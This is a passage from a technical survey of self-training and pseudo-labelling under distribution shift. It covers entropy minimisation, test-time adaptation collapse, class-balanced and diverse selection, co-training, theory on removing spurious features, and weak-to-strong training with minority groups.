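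Hard pseudo-labels also make a model more certain of what it already predicts. Suppose a model computes a score t for each digit, where a positive score means "2", a negative score means "4", and a score further from zero means more certainty. Chen and colleagues replace the entropy with a simpler function of similar shape, exp(−|t|). The pseudo-label y is the sign of t, +1 or −1, and the pseudo-label loss is exp(−yt). Just after labelling, yt equals |t|, so pseudo-labelling and entropy minimisation have the same loss and take the same training step, which moves the score further from zero on the side where it already lies. If the labels are recomputed at every step, the two methods remain identical, and Chen and colleagues prove that they reach the same solution. They differ only when labels stay fixed for longer. A digit's score may then cross zero because of what the model learned from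 other digits, in which case the old pseudo-label pulls the score back, while entropy minimisation pushes it further in the new direction.

Chen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, entropy minimisation shrinks the weight on a spurious feature, even though neither loss refers to colour or shape.

### Adapting a model during use

Entropy minimisation is the most common approach to test-time adaptation, in which a model updates itself on the unlabelled inputs it receives during use, without access to the training data. The standard method, Tent, changes only the parameters that rescale and shift the signals inside the network. Because no loss on labelled data constrains the model, an initial skew in its predictions can grow until it predicts the same class for every input.

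In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) traced this collapse in a breast cancer detector trained on tissue images from one hospital and in a general image classifier with 1,000 classes. The table gives the share of images in one class.

| Target images | Class | True share | Predicted before adaptation | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
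| Tissue, hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Photographs with artificial fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

At hospital 5, different equipment or staining had shifted the network's representations of more than half of the tumour images across the decision boundary, where they mixed with those of normal images. Entropy minimisation tightens existing groups, so it pushed this mixed group further into "normal". At hospital 4, the initial skew was milder and adaptation nearly removed it.

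Their remedy divides each input's entropy by the share of its predicted class. At hospital 5, a "normal" prediction gets a weight of 0.59 and a "tumour" prediction a weight of 3.33, so both classes contribute equally to training. Averaged over all pairs of hospitals, a standard network had a balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on each class) of 87.4% before adaptation, 87.9% with Tent and 96.5% with the reweighting. Gains were much smaller on other medical data, and on brain scans one of the two networks did slightly worse than without adaptation. The weights also depend on a good running estimate of the predicted shares. With one network, when each batch of photographs came mostly from a single class, the reweighting reached 56.2% and a rival method reached 86.4%.

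Two other papers from 2026 found the same mechanism in other settings. *CAMA* (2026) reports it in models that match images with text. Corrupted images produce more similar internal features, which skews the predictions. The paper adds a term to keep predictions spread over the classes, but giving that term too much weight hinders adaptation. *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (2026) studies images that are mostly background, where adaptation can erase the object altogether. It notes that filtering out uncertain predictions changes the course of training but supplies no corrective examples of the rarer class.

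Another way to handle a large shift is to adapt in small steps. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation*, argue that adapting in one step amplifies errors in the pseudo-labels. They generate artificial samples that lie between the training and target data, and update the classifier on each intermediate set in turn.

### How a threshold loses a rare class

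A confidence threshold can start a similar spiral in ordinary self-training. Suppose a labelled training set has 180 X-rays of healthy patients and 20 of patients with a disease, and a new hospital supplies 1,000 unlabelled X-rays, of which 100 show the disease. The teacher was trained on few cases of the disease, so it rarely predicts it with high confidence. With a threshold of 95%, it correctly labels 720 X-rays of healthy patients and only 10 of sick ones, and its predictions for the rest fall below the threshold.

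| | Healthy | Diseased | Share diseased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled training set | 180 | 20 | 10% |
| All unlabelled X-rays | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| X-rays above the threshold | 720 | 10 | 1.4% |
| Training set for the student | 900 | 30 | 3.2% |

Although every pseudo-label here is correct, the student's training set is three times as skewed as the teacher's. The odds of disease in the training set have dropped from 1:9 to 1:30, so by Bayes' theorem, a student calibrated to its own training set gives odds of disease 0.3 times as high as the teacher did for the same X-ray. In the next round, a patient to whom the teacher gave a 95% chance of disease gets 85% from the student and falls below the threshold. To pass, a sick patient now needs an X-ray to which the teacher would have given a 98.4% chance of disease, while a healthy patient needs only an 85% chance of being healthy.

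Experiments show the same drift. Akiba, Matsuo and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Label Proportion Prior for Class-Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning*, trained FixMatch on versions of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class was 10 to 100 times the size of the smallest. The model predicted the largest class too often and the smallest ones too rarely. Li and colleagues found that self-training made segmentation of street scenes much less accurate for riders and bicycles. Rarity was only part of the reason. Some classes also change more in appearance between the training and target images, so the model's predictions for them start out less confident.

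### Class-balanced selection

The direct remedy is to choose pseudo-labels separately for each class. *Segmenting across places* (2022) explains that in class-balanced self-training, which Zou and colleagues developed for segmentation, the confidence threshold depends on the class. If the X-ray teacher labels 940 patients healthy and 60 diseased, one could keep the more confident half of each group. That leaves 470 healthy and 30 diseased, so 6% are labelled diseased instead of 1.4%. But the lower threshold for the rare class lets in more wrong labels.

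Akiba and colleagues leave the selection alone and add a penalty for predicting classes in the wrong proportions:

L = −Σₖ qₖ log p̂ₖ,

where p̂ₖ is the average probability of class k over a batch of unlabelled inputs and qₖ is the share of class k in the labelled data. The penalty is smallest when the two agree. Since a small batch rarely has exactly the overall proportions, they vary qₖ at random from step to step, as sampling would. This raised FixMatch's accuracy from 80.8% to 81.9% under the mildest imbalance and from 71.1% to 72.8% under the strongest, where an older rebalancing method, CReST, reached 73.0%. It also found many more members of the rarest class. But the penalty assumes that the labelled and unlabelled data have the same class mix. An estimate of the target proportions could take the place of qₖ, as long as attribute skew has not distorted it.

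Other recent work tries to avoid this assumption. A network tends to give higher raw scores to classes it predicts too often, so Li and colleagues shift the scores of every class towards a common distribution during training, without knowing the target proportions. This consistently helped the classes that the network had predicted too rarely. *Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) estimates the class proportions of the unlabelled data in advance and adjusts how often each class enters training as the model changes. *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (2026) points out that such methods still do poorly when the unlabelled data include classes that the training set lacks.

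Balancing the classes does not protect against attribute skew, since the colour rule already assigns the labels "2" and "4" to equal numbers of target digits. Even with a better teacher, the most confidently labelled 2s may all be purple, and a student trained on equal numbers of purple 2s and green 4s learns nothing new about green 2s.

### Selecting for diversity

Tepeli and Gonçalves (2024), in *DCAST*, therefore also require variety within each class. In each round their method works as follows.

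1. For each class, take the most confident predictions above a threshold, but several times more than needed. With a diversity setting of 10 and three places per class, this gives up to 30 candidates.
2. Measure how far apart the candidates are, preferably in the model's own representation, which for a neural network is the output of its last hidden layer.
3. Group the candidates of each class into as many clusters as there are places, here three.
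4. Add the most confident candidate from each cluster to the training set with its pseudo-label, and retrain.

The process ends after a fixed number of rounds, when the unlabelled data run out, or when accuracy on labelled validation data stops improving.

To test diverse selection, Tepeli and Gonçalves built biased training sets from 11 datasets. In each class, they drew 90% of the labelled examples from one cluster of similar examples and 10% from the rest of the class. The unlabelled data kept the original mix. With neural networks, diverse selection did significantly better than training without unlabelled data on all 11 datasets. Conventional self-training, which took the most confident predictions regardless of class, did significantly worse than no self-training on 10 of them.

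Most of this gain came from balancing the classes, which by itself helped on 10 datasets. Self-training of any kind made little difference to random forests and logistic regression on most datasets, perhaps because these models were more strongly regularised and so changed less in response to new examples. DCAST also did better than six other adaptation techniques, but it had a separate, larger pool of unlabelled data, while they used the smaller unlabelled test set.

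The biased training sets still contained some examples from outside the favoured cluster, so the teacher had a basis for labelling the rest of the class. Selecting diverse examples is riskier when the training set has no examples of some combination of digit and colour, such as green 2s. If a teacher that relies on colour confidently labels green 2s as "4", the clustering step may select them because they look different from the other candidates for "4". They would then be added to the training set with the wrong label.

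### Two models that label for each other

A teacher cannot correct its own confident errors, but a different model might. Jain and colleagues trained pairs of models that relied on different features. One received only the edges in each image, which preserve shape but lose most colour and texture. The other could use only small patches, so it relied on colour and texture. In co-training, each model labels the unlabelled images on which it is most confident, and both then train on the combined pseudo-labels.

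They tested this on two labelled sets with a perfect spurious correlation. In the first, every class of object had its own colour tint. In the second, made from CelebA face photos, the task was to tell men from women. All the women were blond, and none of the men were. The test data did not have the correlation. The table shows results with unlabelled data that also lacked the correlation and, for the faces, with unlabelled data that had the same correlation as the labelled data.

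| Unlabelled data | Model | Labelled data only | After self-training | After co-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, no skew | Shape | 56.0% | 57.3% | 57.7% |
| Objects, no skew | Texture | 13.1% | 13.5% | 55.3% |
| Faces, no skew | Shape | 80.9% | 85.7% | 89.6% |
| Faces, no skew | Texture | 69.4% | 64.9% | 91.4% |
| Faces, same skew | Shape | 80.9% | 80.5% | 82.2% |
| Faces, same skew | Texture | 69.4% | 69.2% | 76.5% |

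Plain self-training hardly helped the texture model on the objects and made it worse on the faces, even though the unlabelled data contained many images that contradicted the shortcut. The model labelled blond men as women and then trained on those labels. Pseudo-labels from the shape model stopped the texture model from reinforcing its own errors in this way.

For the objects, however, the pair did no better than the shape model alone. An ordinary network reached 57.9% when trained on the pair's pseudo-labels and 57.8% when trained on those from the self-trained shape model. The benefit there came from the researchers' choice of a model that could barely detect the tint. For the faces, combining the two models did help, with 92.0% for the pair and 86.6% for the shape model alone. Most of that gain was on women who were not blond, where accuracy rose from 77% to 87%. For blond men it rose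 from 78% to 79%, well within the margin of error for 180 test images.

When the unlabelled faces had the same skew, they included no blond men or dark-haired women. Labelling them by hair colour was therefore almost always correct, and self-training only added more examples of the same kind. Co-training still raised the texture model's accuracy by seven points. Jain and colleagues attribute this to the shape model's mistakes, which did not follow hair colour, so hair colour no longer predicted the pseudo-labels perfectly. But an ordinary network trained on the pair's pseudo-labels reached only 78.5%, less than the shape model's 80.9% before it saw any unlabelled data.

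## When self-training removes a spurious feature and when it strengthens one

In Jain and colleagues' experiments with faces, self-training on the same unlabelled images helped the shape-based classifier and harmed the texture-based one. Chen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, self-training on target data drives the weight on a spurious feature to zero without identifying which feature is spurious. Their proof covers only a linear classifier, but its central calculation also helps explain cases where self-training fails.

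### The linear model

Each input has a signal part x₁, such as the shape of a digit, and a spurious part x₂, such as its colour. Colour correlates with the label in the training set. In the target data it varies along a bell curve around zero, independently of both shape and label, and the two classes are equally common. The classifier computes a score

t = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

and answers "2" if the score is positive and "4" if it is negative.

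Training starts from the weights w = (w₁, w₂) that the classifier learned on the labelled data. From then on it uses only unlabelled target inputs, each with the loss exp(−|t|), the stand-in for entropy described earlier. If L(w) is the average of this loss, one step of training is

w ← (w − η∇L(w)) / ‖w − η∇L(w)‖,

where η is a small step size. The numerator moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and the division rescales them to length one. Without the rescaling, doubling every weight would lower the loss without changing a single prediction. With it, the weight on shape can grow only if the weight on colour shrinks, and the reverse.

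The algorithm has no information about which features are spurious. The result still holds if a rotation mixes shape and colour, so that every measured feature contains some of both.

### Colour as noise in the score

When colour varies among digits of the same shape, the shape contributes a constant μ = w₁·x₁ to the score, and the colour adds random noise whose standard deviation σ grows with the colour weight. Training therefore reduces the colour weight if more noise raises the expected loss, and increases it if more noise lowers the expected loss.

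| Score from shape alone, μ | Expected loss without noise | Expected loss with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.699 |
| 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.408 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.153 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.056 |

The function exp(−|t|) has a sharp peak at zero and flattens on both sides. If noise moves the score from μ = 3 to 2.5 half the time and to 3.5 the other half, the losses are 0.082 and 0.030. They average 0.056, which is higher than the loss of 0.050 without noise. At μ = 0, any noise moves the score off the peak and lowers the loss. So digits with a clear shape push the colour weight down, and digits with an ambiguous shape push it up.

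Whether more noise raises or lowers the expected loss for a digit depends on its shape score and on how much noise there already is. With σ = 0.1, more noise raises the loss for any digit whose shape score is further than about 0.21 from zero. This threshold is about 0.76 with σ = 0.5 and about 1.30 with σ = 1. So the more a classifier relies on colour, the clearer a digit's shape must be before training on it reduces that reliance. This makes the process self-reinforcing. A fall in σ lowers the threshold, so a further fall reduces the expected loss for more digits, and a rise in σ has the opposite effect.

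Training removes the colour noise whether or not the shape score favours the correct digit. If a badly written 4 has a shape score of 3 in favour of "2", the model ends up classifying it as a 2 in every colour. Self-training of this kind corrects mistakes that come from colour, but not those that come from shape.

### Two counterexamples

Chen and colleagues give two cases in which training strengthens the spurious feature. In the simpler one, the initial classifier ignores shape, so μ is zero for every digit and any increase in the colour weight lowers the loss. Such a classifier would be right on only half of the target data, so requiring good accuracy or a low loss at the start might exclude this case.

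Their other counterexample shows that a low loss is not enough. Suppose that 99% of the digits have shape scores of 10 or −10, all on the correct side, that the other 1% have a shape score of 0, and that σ is 0.5. The classifier is 99.5% accurate and its average loss is only 0.007. But the loss is almost flat at a score of 10, so each unit of extra noise raises the loss on a clear digit by only 0.00003, while it lowers the loss on an ambiguous one by 0.45. Even though only 1% of the digits are ambiguous, their total effect is more than a hundred times larger, and the colour weight grows. If the clear digits had scores of 3 or −3 instead, each would contribute 0.028, and together they would easily outweigh the ambiguous ones. To shrink the colour weight, training needs examples that the classifier gets right with moderate confidence, and this dataset has none.

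### What the theorem requires

The assumptions of the theorem exclude both cases.

- **Smooth, single-peaked components.** The signal in the target data is a mixture of components, such as different handwriting styles. Along any direction, the curvature of each component's log-density lies between −β and −α, for positive constants α and β. This keeps the components from being too wide or too narrow, and it rules out isolated spikes like those in the example above.
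- **Separation.** Some classifier that uses only the signal has an average loss of at most τκ, where τ is the share of the smallest component and κ is a constant that depends on α and β.
- **A decent start.** The initial classifier also has a loss of at most τκ. Its signal weights have a length of at least one half, and its noise variance σ² is below a small bound, which is 0.03 at most for the constant that the paper suggests.

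Under these conditions, the length of the spurious weights falls below any chosen ε after a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). The proof shows that each step shrinks the spurious weights and preserves the conditions for the next. With a finite sample, the number of unlabelled inputs the proof requires grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes up to 16 times as much data. The theorem gives no bound on the final accuracy, but Chen and colleagues also proved that training reaches the most accurate classifier possible when the signal is a single number that follows a bell curve in each class.

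The theorem's constants are far stricter than self-training needs in practice. For bell curves with a variance of one, the paper's formula puts κ at about 10⁻¹², which would place the centre of each class nearly 30 standard deviations from the boundary. In a simulation with two signal features and two spurious ones, the classes overlapped so much that no classifier could exceed 97.5% accuracy. Self-training still raised accuracy from 95.9% to that limit and reduced both spurious weights from 0.33 to zero. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining the mechanism than for checking whether self-training will work on a real dataset.

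### Tests on faces and coloured digits

Chen and colleagues then trained small neural networks on images in which colour and shape were not separate inputs. The table shows accuracy on the target data.

| Task | Before self-training | After |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces, man or woman | 81% | 88% |
| Coloured digits, two classes | 94% | 96% |
| Coloured digits, ten classes, colour correlation 0.95 | 82% | 91% |
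| Coloured digits, ten classes, colour correlation 0.97 | 72% | 67% |

In the ten-class task, colour varied on a continuous scale and each digit had its own band. A training image got a colour from its digit's band with a probability of 0.95 or 0.97, and a random colour otherwise. Target images always had random colours. Raising the correlation by two points lowered the starting accuracy to 72%, after which self-training made the network worse. That network was 98% accurate on new images from the training source, so ordinary validation would have given no warning. (The two runs also differed in length, with 300 passes over the data at 0.95 and 50 at 0.97.)

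Jain and colleagues' results on faces fit the same pattern, since the classifier that started at 81% improved and the one that started at 69% got worse. But there is no general cut-off between 72% and 81%, because their shape-based model for tinted objects started at only 56% and still gained a point.

The CelebA training set had 1,250 blond men and 1,749 women who were not blond. The 57,000 unlabelled faces kept the dataset's natural mix, in which blond men are rare. The theory assumes that hair colour is independent of sex in the target data, but here the two were correlated in the opposite direction from the training set. The unlabelled images therefore contradicted the shortcut more often than they would have under independence. Training also kept the loss on the labelled images. Self-training mostly corrected predictions for blond women, men with darker hair, and people with hats or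 unusual hairstyles.

The researchers checked the mechanism directly on the two-class digits. For each of 10,000 greyscale test images, they drew 1,000 random colours and measured the mean and spread of the network's scores, which correspond to μ and σ. The theory predicts that self-training moves the mean further from zero on the same side and reduces the spread. Both happened for 9,251 images. Self-training corrected 349 predictions, 271 of them in the predicted way, and made 86 correct ones wrong. Of these 86, 45 also fit the theory, because the network misjudged the digit's shape and had been right before only because of its colour.

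### When average accuracy hides a stronger shortcut

Self-training can harm some groups even when the model starts with good average accuracy. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) tested Tent, the standard method for minimising entropy during use, on larger networks and two biased datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Before adaptation | Tent | DeYO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Average | 83.2% | 83.0% | 87.4% |
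| Waterbirds | Worst group | 64.9% | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Coloured MNIST | Average | 63.4% | 57.1% | 78.2% |
| Coloured MNIST | Worst group | 20.1% | 9.8% | 67.4% |

The Waterbirds network started with higher average accuracy than the ten-class digit network that improved in Chen and colleagues' tests. Tent barely changed that average, but it lowered accuracy on the worst group by almost 11 points. Four other adaptation methods also lowered worst-group accuracy on both datasets. Selecting confident predictions would not have helped, because within the worst Waterbirds group, the quarter of images with the lowest prediction entropy had the lowest accuracy. The network's high confidence on those images came from the background.

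The paper derives a condition under which a confident example does harm to a linear classifier. Let v be the features of an input and ŷ its predicted label, +1 or −1. A training step on this input adds a multiple of ŷv to the weights, which changes the gap between the two classes' average scores by a multiple of

ŷ v · (m₊ − m₋),

where m₊ and m₋ are the average features of the two classes in the target data. If this number is negative, the step brings the classes closer together. Suppose that 2s score 0.8 higher than 4s on a shape feature, but that purple is 60 percentage points more common among the target's 4s. A purple 4 with a shape feature of 0.1, which the classifier confidently labels "2", gives 0.1 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = −0.52. If purple were equally common in both classes, the result would be +0.08, and the step would do little either way. The condition therefore matters most when the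 correlation reverses, as it does in Coloured MNIST.

*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* proposes a remedy called DeYO, which cuts each image into patches, shuffles them and runs the network again. If the probability of the predicted class hardly falls, the prediction did not depend on the object's shape, and DeYO leaves the image out of training. DeYO was the only method tested that raised accuracy on the worst Coloured MNIST group above 50%. As with recolouring the digits, someone has to decide which feature should count.

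Entropy is a poor guide to what a network has learned. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO five times on blurred photographs, changing only the random seed. The final entropy barely varied, from 0.241 to 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy reached only 34.6% accuracy. They propose adapting several copies of the network's adjustable parameters at once, with a penalty if the copies respond to the same changes in the input, and averaging their predictions. This gained one to four percentage points over existing methods. The method makes the result less dependent on one unlucky run, but it doesn't reveal which copy has learned the right rule.

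### Starting accuracy and the number of rounds

A decent starting accuracy may not always be necessary. *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) removed every target image that the classifier initially got right, which left a starting accuracy of zero. Entropy minimisation still worked almost as well as it did with those images included. In the first iterations, it moved the images' internal representations towards the average representations of the training classes. After many more iterations, it moved them away from all the training data, and accuracy collapsed. The paper's example uses photographs with added noise, where no attribute systematically points to the wrong class. Starting accuracy may matter less in that situation than when errors follow a shortcut.

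Stopping self-training at the right time can matter even without a spurious feature. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) analyses linear regression with more features than examples. The first model learns from noisy labels, and each later model fits the previous one's predictions on new inputs. A model can only learn about directions in which its inputs vary, so every round loses some information. Random noise from the original labels disappears quickly, while the true signal fades more slowly if it lies along a direction in which the inputs vary a lot.

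Their formulas give the errors below for a case with twice as many features as examples. The signal lies along a direction with 25 times the variance of the other directions, and the signal's squared length and the label noise variance are both one.

| Rounds of self-training | Error from lost signal | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
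| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.91 |

Two rounds are best here, and by the fourth most of the benefit is gone. Wu and colleagues also show how to estimate the best stopping time from data. But this kind of filtering preserves directions with high variance whether or not they predict the label, so it would not by itself remove a spurious feature that varies strongly, as colour often does.

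### Contrastive pre-training as a better start

If the initial classifier relies too much on the spurious feature, unlabelled data may help improve it before self-training begins. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023) did this with contrastive pre-training in *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*. They trained a network, without labels, to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same image and different representations to different images. They then trained a classifier on these representations using the labelled data, and finally applied self-training.

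Their toy model resembles Chen and colleagues' model. The label y is +1 or −1, and the signal separates the classes perfectly with a margin γ in both datasets. Each of the d spurious features equals y in the training set but is independent noise with standard deviation s in the target data. Ordinary training gives the signal a weight proportional to γ and the spurious features a combined weight proportional to √d, so when d is large, the spurious features outweigh the signal, even though the signal alone would have been sufficient.

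In the main example, γ is 0.5, d is 20 and s is 1. After rescaling the weights to length one, the signal contributes about 0.06 to the score and the spurious features add noise of about 0.99. Before self-training, the classifier is right on 52% of the target data. With that much noise, the signal would have to contribute about 1.3 for self-training to reduce the spurious weight, so self-training increases it and accuracy falls to about 50%.

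In the simplified form of the theorem, self-training after ordinary training ends with accuracy near 50% if γ is less than half of s and s is at least 1, and with nearly perfect accuracy if γ is at least s. The exact condition also depends on d. In the simulations, the change between the two outcomes is abrupt, as one would expect from a process that reinforces itself.

Contrastive pre-training shifts this transition. In the toy model, an altered copy of an input is made by multiplying each feature by its own random number between 0 and 1. Pre-training learns combinations of features that differ between inputs but stay similar across altered copies of one input. The signal features vary together in both datasets, so the random scaling changes their sum fairly little. The spurious features vary together only in the training set. In the target data they are unrelated noise, so the scaling changes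 their sum much more. The representation therefore amplifies the signal relative to the spurious features, if the unlabelled data include target inputs with enough noise in those features.

It does not eliminate the spurious features, because half of the unlabelled data come from the training source, where those features remain consistent. A classifier trained with source labels still relies on them somewhat, but little enough that self-training removes most of the remaining reliance. In the example, the combination reaches nearly perfect accuracy.

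Garg and colleagues tested the combination on eight image benchmarks, using FixMatch for self-training. The table shows target accuracy for four of them and the average over all eight.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Self-training | Contrastive pre-training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 (animals, new subtypes) | 60.3% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 82.2% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 56.5% | 56.8% | 61.8% | 65.3% |
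| VisDA (objects, new image styles) | 20.9% | 38.0% | 63.5% | 70.1% |
| Office-Home (objects, new image styles) | 9.5% | 10.5% | 22.6% | 27.1% |
| Average of eight datasets | 48.9% | 57.0% | 62.4% | 67.6% |

The gains from the two methods were largely additive. When the labelled and unlabelled images came from the same source, adding self-training to contrastive pre-training raised average accuracy by only 0.8 points, from 79.3% to 80.1%. The pre-training also had to include the target images. Pre-training on source images alone and then applying self-training gave about the same average accuracy as contrastive pre-training on both source and target images without self-training.

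Each method's contribution was measured by freezing the trained networks and fitting a new final layer, once with source labels and once with target labels. The layer fitted with target labels shows the best target performance the representation allows. Contrastive pre-training raised this limit by about 14 points. Self-training changed it little but improved the final layer trained on source labels, so more of what the network had already learned carried over to the target data.

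These benchmarks are weaker evidence about spurious features than their averages might suggest, because they involve new subtypes, places and image styles rather than one attribute that the researchers deliberately tied to the label. Plain self-training also improved accuracy on all eight, even on Office-Home, where the initial classifier was right less than 10% of the time, so the harmful effect in the toy model did not appear in these averages. A related effect appeared when the researchers updated a whole network on a finite sample without the usual image alterations. The network fitted its own confident mistakes, and accuracy fell more than 10% below that of contrastive pre-training alone.

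The setting also assumes no label skew, and Chen and colleagues' theory requires the classes to be equally common in the target data. Neither result covers self-training when there is a spurious feature and the class proportions also change. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) found that a change in the share of minority examples can also matter for strong students with weaker teachers.

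### Theory for deep networks

Later work replaced the linear classifier and the bell curves with assumptions about which inputs are close to each other. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, call two inputs neighbours if slightly altered versions of them coincide. They assume expansion, which means that any small set of inputs from one class has neighbours in that class that are together at least c times as common as the set. They also assume that slight alterations can change the class of only a small share δ of inputs.

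A student then trains to match the teacher's pseudo-labels and to give the same answer for all altered versions of an input. If the teacher is wrong on less than a third of every class and c is greater than 3, the student's error is at most

2/(c − 1) × (teacher's error) + 2c/(c − 1) × δ.

With a teacher error of 10%, c = 6 and δ = 0.5%, the bound is 4% + 1.2% = 5.2%. The student can improve on the teacher because a wrongly labelled 2 has many correctly labelled 2s around it. If the student must give neighbours the same label, it can match more pseudo-labels by labelling the whole neighbourhood correctly.

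For a spurious feature, the guarantee depends largely on whether the alterations connect the groups. Suppose that half of the target 2s are green and that no alteration turns a green digit purple. The green 2s then have only each other as neighbours. If the teacher mislabels 10% of all 2s, and all of those errors are green, the set of errors can expand at most fivefold, to 50%, so the theorem can still apply. At 20%, the set can expand only two and a half times, and the guarantee fails. For the theorem to apply, the teacher must label more than two thirds of the green 2s correctly, whereas a teacher that labels by colour gets all of them wrong.

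Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, removed the requirement that the teacher be accurate on the target data. They divide both datasets into matching subpopulations, for example poodles eating dog food in the training data and Labradors eating meat in the target data. The student matches the teacher only on training inputs, but it must give consistent answers to neighbouring inputs in both datasets. In each training subpopulation, the teacher's most common answer must be the correct class, by a margin γ. If each training subpopulation forms one connected, expanding region with its target counterpart, the correct label spreads to the target data, even if the teacher is wrong on every target input.

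Their bound on the target error is

max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3) × 8rδ/γ,

where r is the largest factor by which any subpopulation becomes more common in the target data. With c = 2, r = 1, γ = 0.8 and δ = 0.1%, it comes to 3%. On benchmarks with new subpopulations, FixMatch did more than 8% better than methods that make the distributions of training and target representations match, which the researchers take as partial support for the theory.

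For the fully correlated digits, where the training set has no green 2s, the theorem gives a guarantee for green 2s only if the alterations link them to purple 2s and not to green 4s. As with FixMatch's agreement requirement, this requires an alteration that changes colour, such as random recolouring.

### Relearning how to use the spurious feature

A spurious feature such as colour can still help predict the label in the target data, as in Sun and colleagues' joint correction, but all the theory so far treats it as something to discard. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves that pseudo-labels can be used to relearn how such a feature relates to the label in the target data, if a separate model already predicts the label from stable features, whose relation to the label is the same everywhere.

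Suppose that a shape model is right on 75% of digits from either class, and that in the target data it agrees with the rule "purple means 2" on 70% of them. Let q be the unknown accuracy of the colour rule. If shape and colour are independent within each class, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.70 = 0.75q + 0.25(1 − q).

The solution is q = 90%, so the student can become more accurate than the teacher that supplied its labels. If colour had no relation to the label, the two would agree half the time, q would be 50%, and the combined model would ignore colour. The method therefore covers the case that Chen and colleagues studied, but does not assume in advance that it holds.

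Correcting for the teacher's errors is essential. A student that treated the pseudo-labels as correct would estimate the colour rule's accuracy at 70%. With the correction, even a shape model only slightly better than chance suffices in theory, given enough unlabelled data.

The method cannot find the stable features from the target data alone. It relies on earlier techniques that compare several labelled datasets in which the spurious correlation differs. With a single training set in which colour and shape always agree, there is no separate shape model to act as the teacher. The method also needs the stable and spurious features to be independent within each class, which fails if, for example, people tend to write their 2s more clearly in purple.

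## Pseudo-labels for large pre-trained models

A pre-trained model has already learned from a large general dataset, such as millions of photographs or web pages, before it is trained on a particular task. Its representation may already separate a bird from its background, or a true statement from a false one. If so, pseudo-labels only have to indicate which of its existing features to use for the task. A student can therefore do better than the teacher that labels its data, and a language model can sometimes label examples well without any teacher. But both methods can select the wrong feature.

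### A weak teacher and a stronger student

In weak-to-strong training, a less capable teacher learns from labelled data and then labels new inputs for a stronger pre-trained student. Liu and colleagues studied the case where both datasets contain a minority group, such as waterbirds on land. The minority share is η_ℓ in the teacher's labelled data, η_u in the student's unlabelled data and η_t in the test data.

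Their theory covers regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. Core features determine the label, and group features show only whether an input belongs to the minority. Both models have fixed representations that mix the two kinds of feature, and training adjusts only a final linear layer. Either model could express the correct rule, so all of the error comes from the limited number of noisy labels. For large datasets with many core features, the expected errors are

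teacher: σ²γ · [ p_T + ‖(η_t − η_ℓ)μ_T‖² / s² ]

student: σ²γ · [ p_TS + ‖(η_u − η_ℓ)μ_T + (η_t − η_u)Ξμ_S‖² / s² ], plus a remainder.

- **σ²γ** is the variance of the label noise times the number of core features per labelled example. Noisier or fewer labels increase both errors.
- **p_T** is one plus the number of group features in the teacher's representation. Each of them gives the teacher another way to fit noise. **p_TS** is the corresponding number for what the student picks up from the teacher, and it is never larger than p_T.
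- **μ_T and μ_S** are the gaps between the average minority input and the average majority input, measured in each model's group features. **s²** is the variance of the group features within a group.
- **Ξ** measures how far the two models' group features overlap. If they have nothing in common, Ξ is zero and p_TS is one.
- **The remainder** becomes negligible when there are many more unlabelled examples than core features.

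If Ξ is zero, the student's error is σ²γ · [1 + (η_u − η_ℓ)²D], where D = ‖μ_T‖²/s² measures how well separated the groups are. The table gives errors in units of σ²γ for D = 20, p_T = 2 and test data in which half the examples are from the minority group.

| Minority share, labelled data | Minority share, unlabelled data | Teacher's error | Student's error | Student's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
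| 5% | 5% | 6.05 | 1.00 | 5.05 |
| 5% | 25% | 6.05 | 1.80 | 4.25 |
| 5% | 50% | 6.05 | 5.05 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 5% | 2.00 | 5.05 | −3.05 |

For a given teacher, the gain falls in proportion to the squared difference between the two shares. In the last row, the student is worse than its teacher, and more pseudo-labels would not help.

The squared difference appears because a linear regression is most accurate near the average of the data it was fitted to, and its error grows with the squared distance from that average. A student that cannot represent the teacher's group features averages the teacher's mistakes over the unlabelled data, so it keeps only the mistake the teacher makes at the average unlabelled input. That mistake is smallest when the labelled and unlabelled data have the same mix. If the two models' group features overlap, the best unlabelled mix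 can differ from the labelled one.

### Tests on four image datasets

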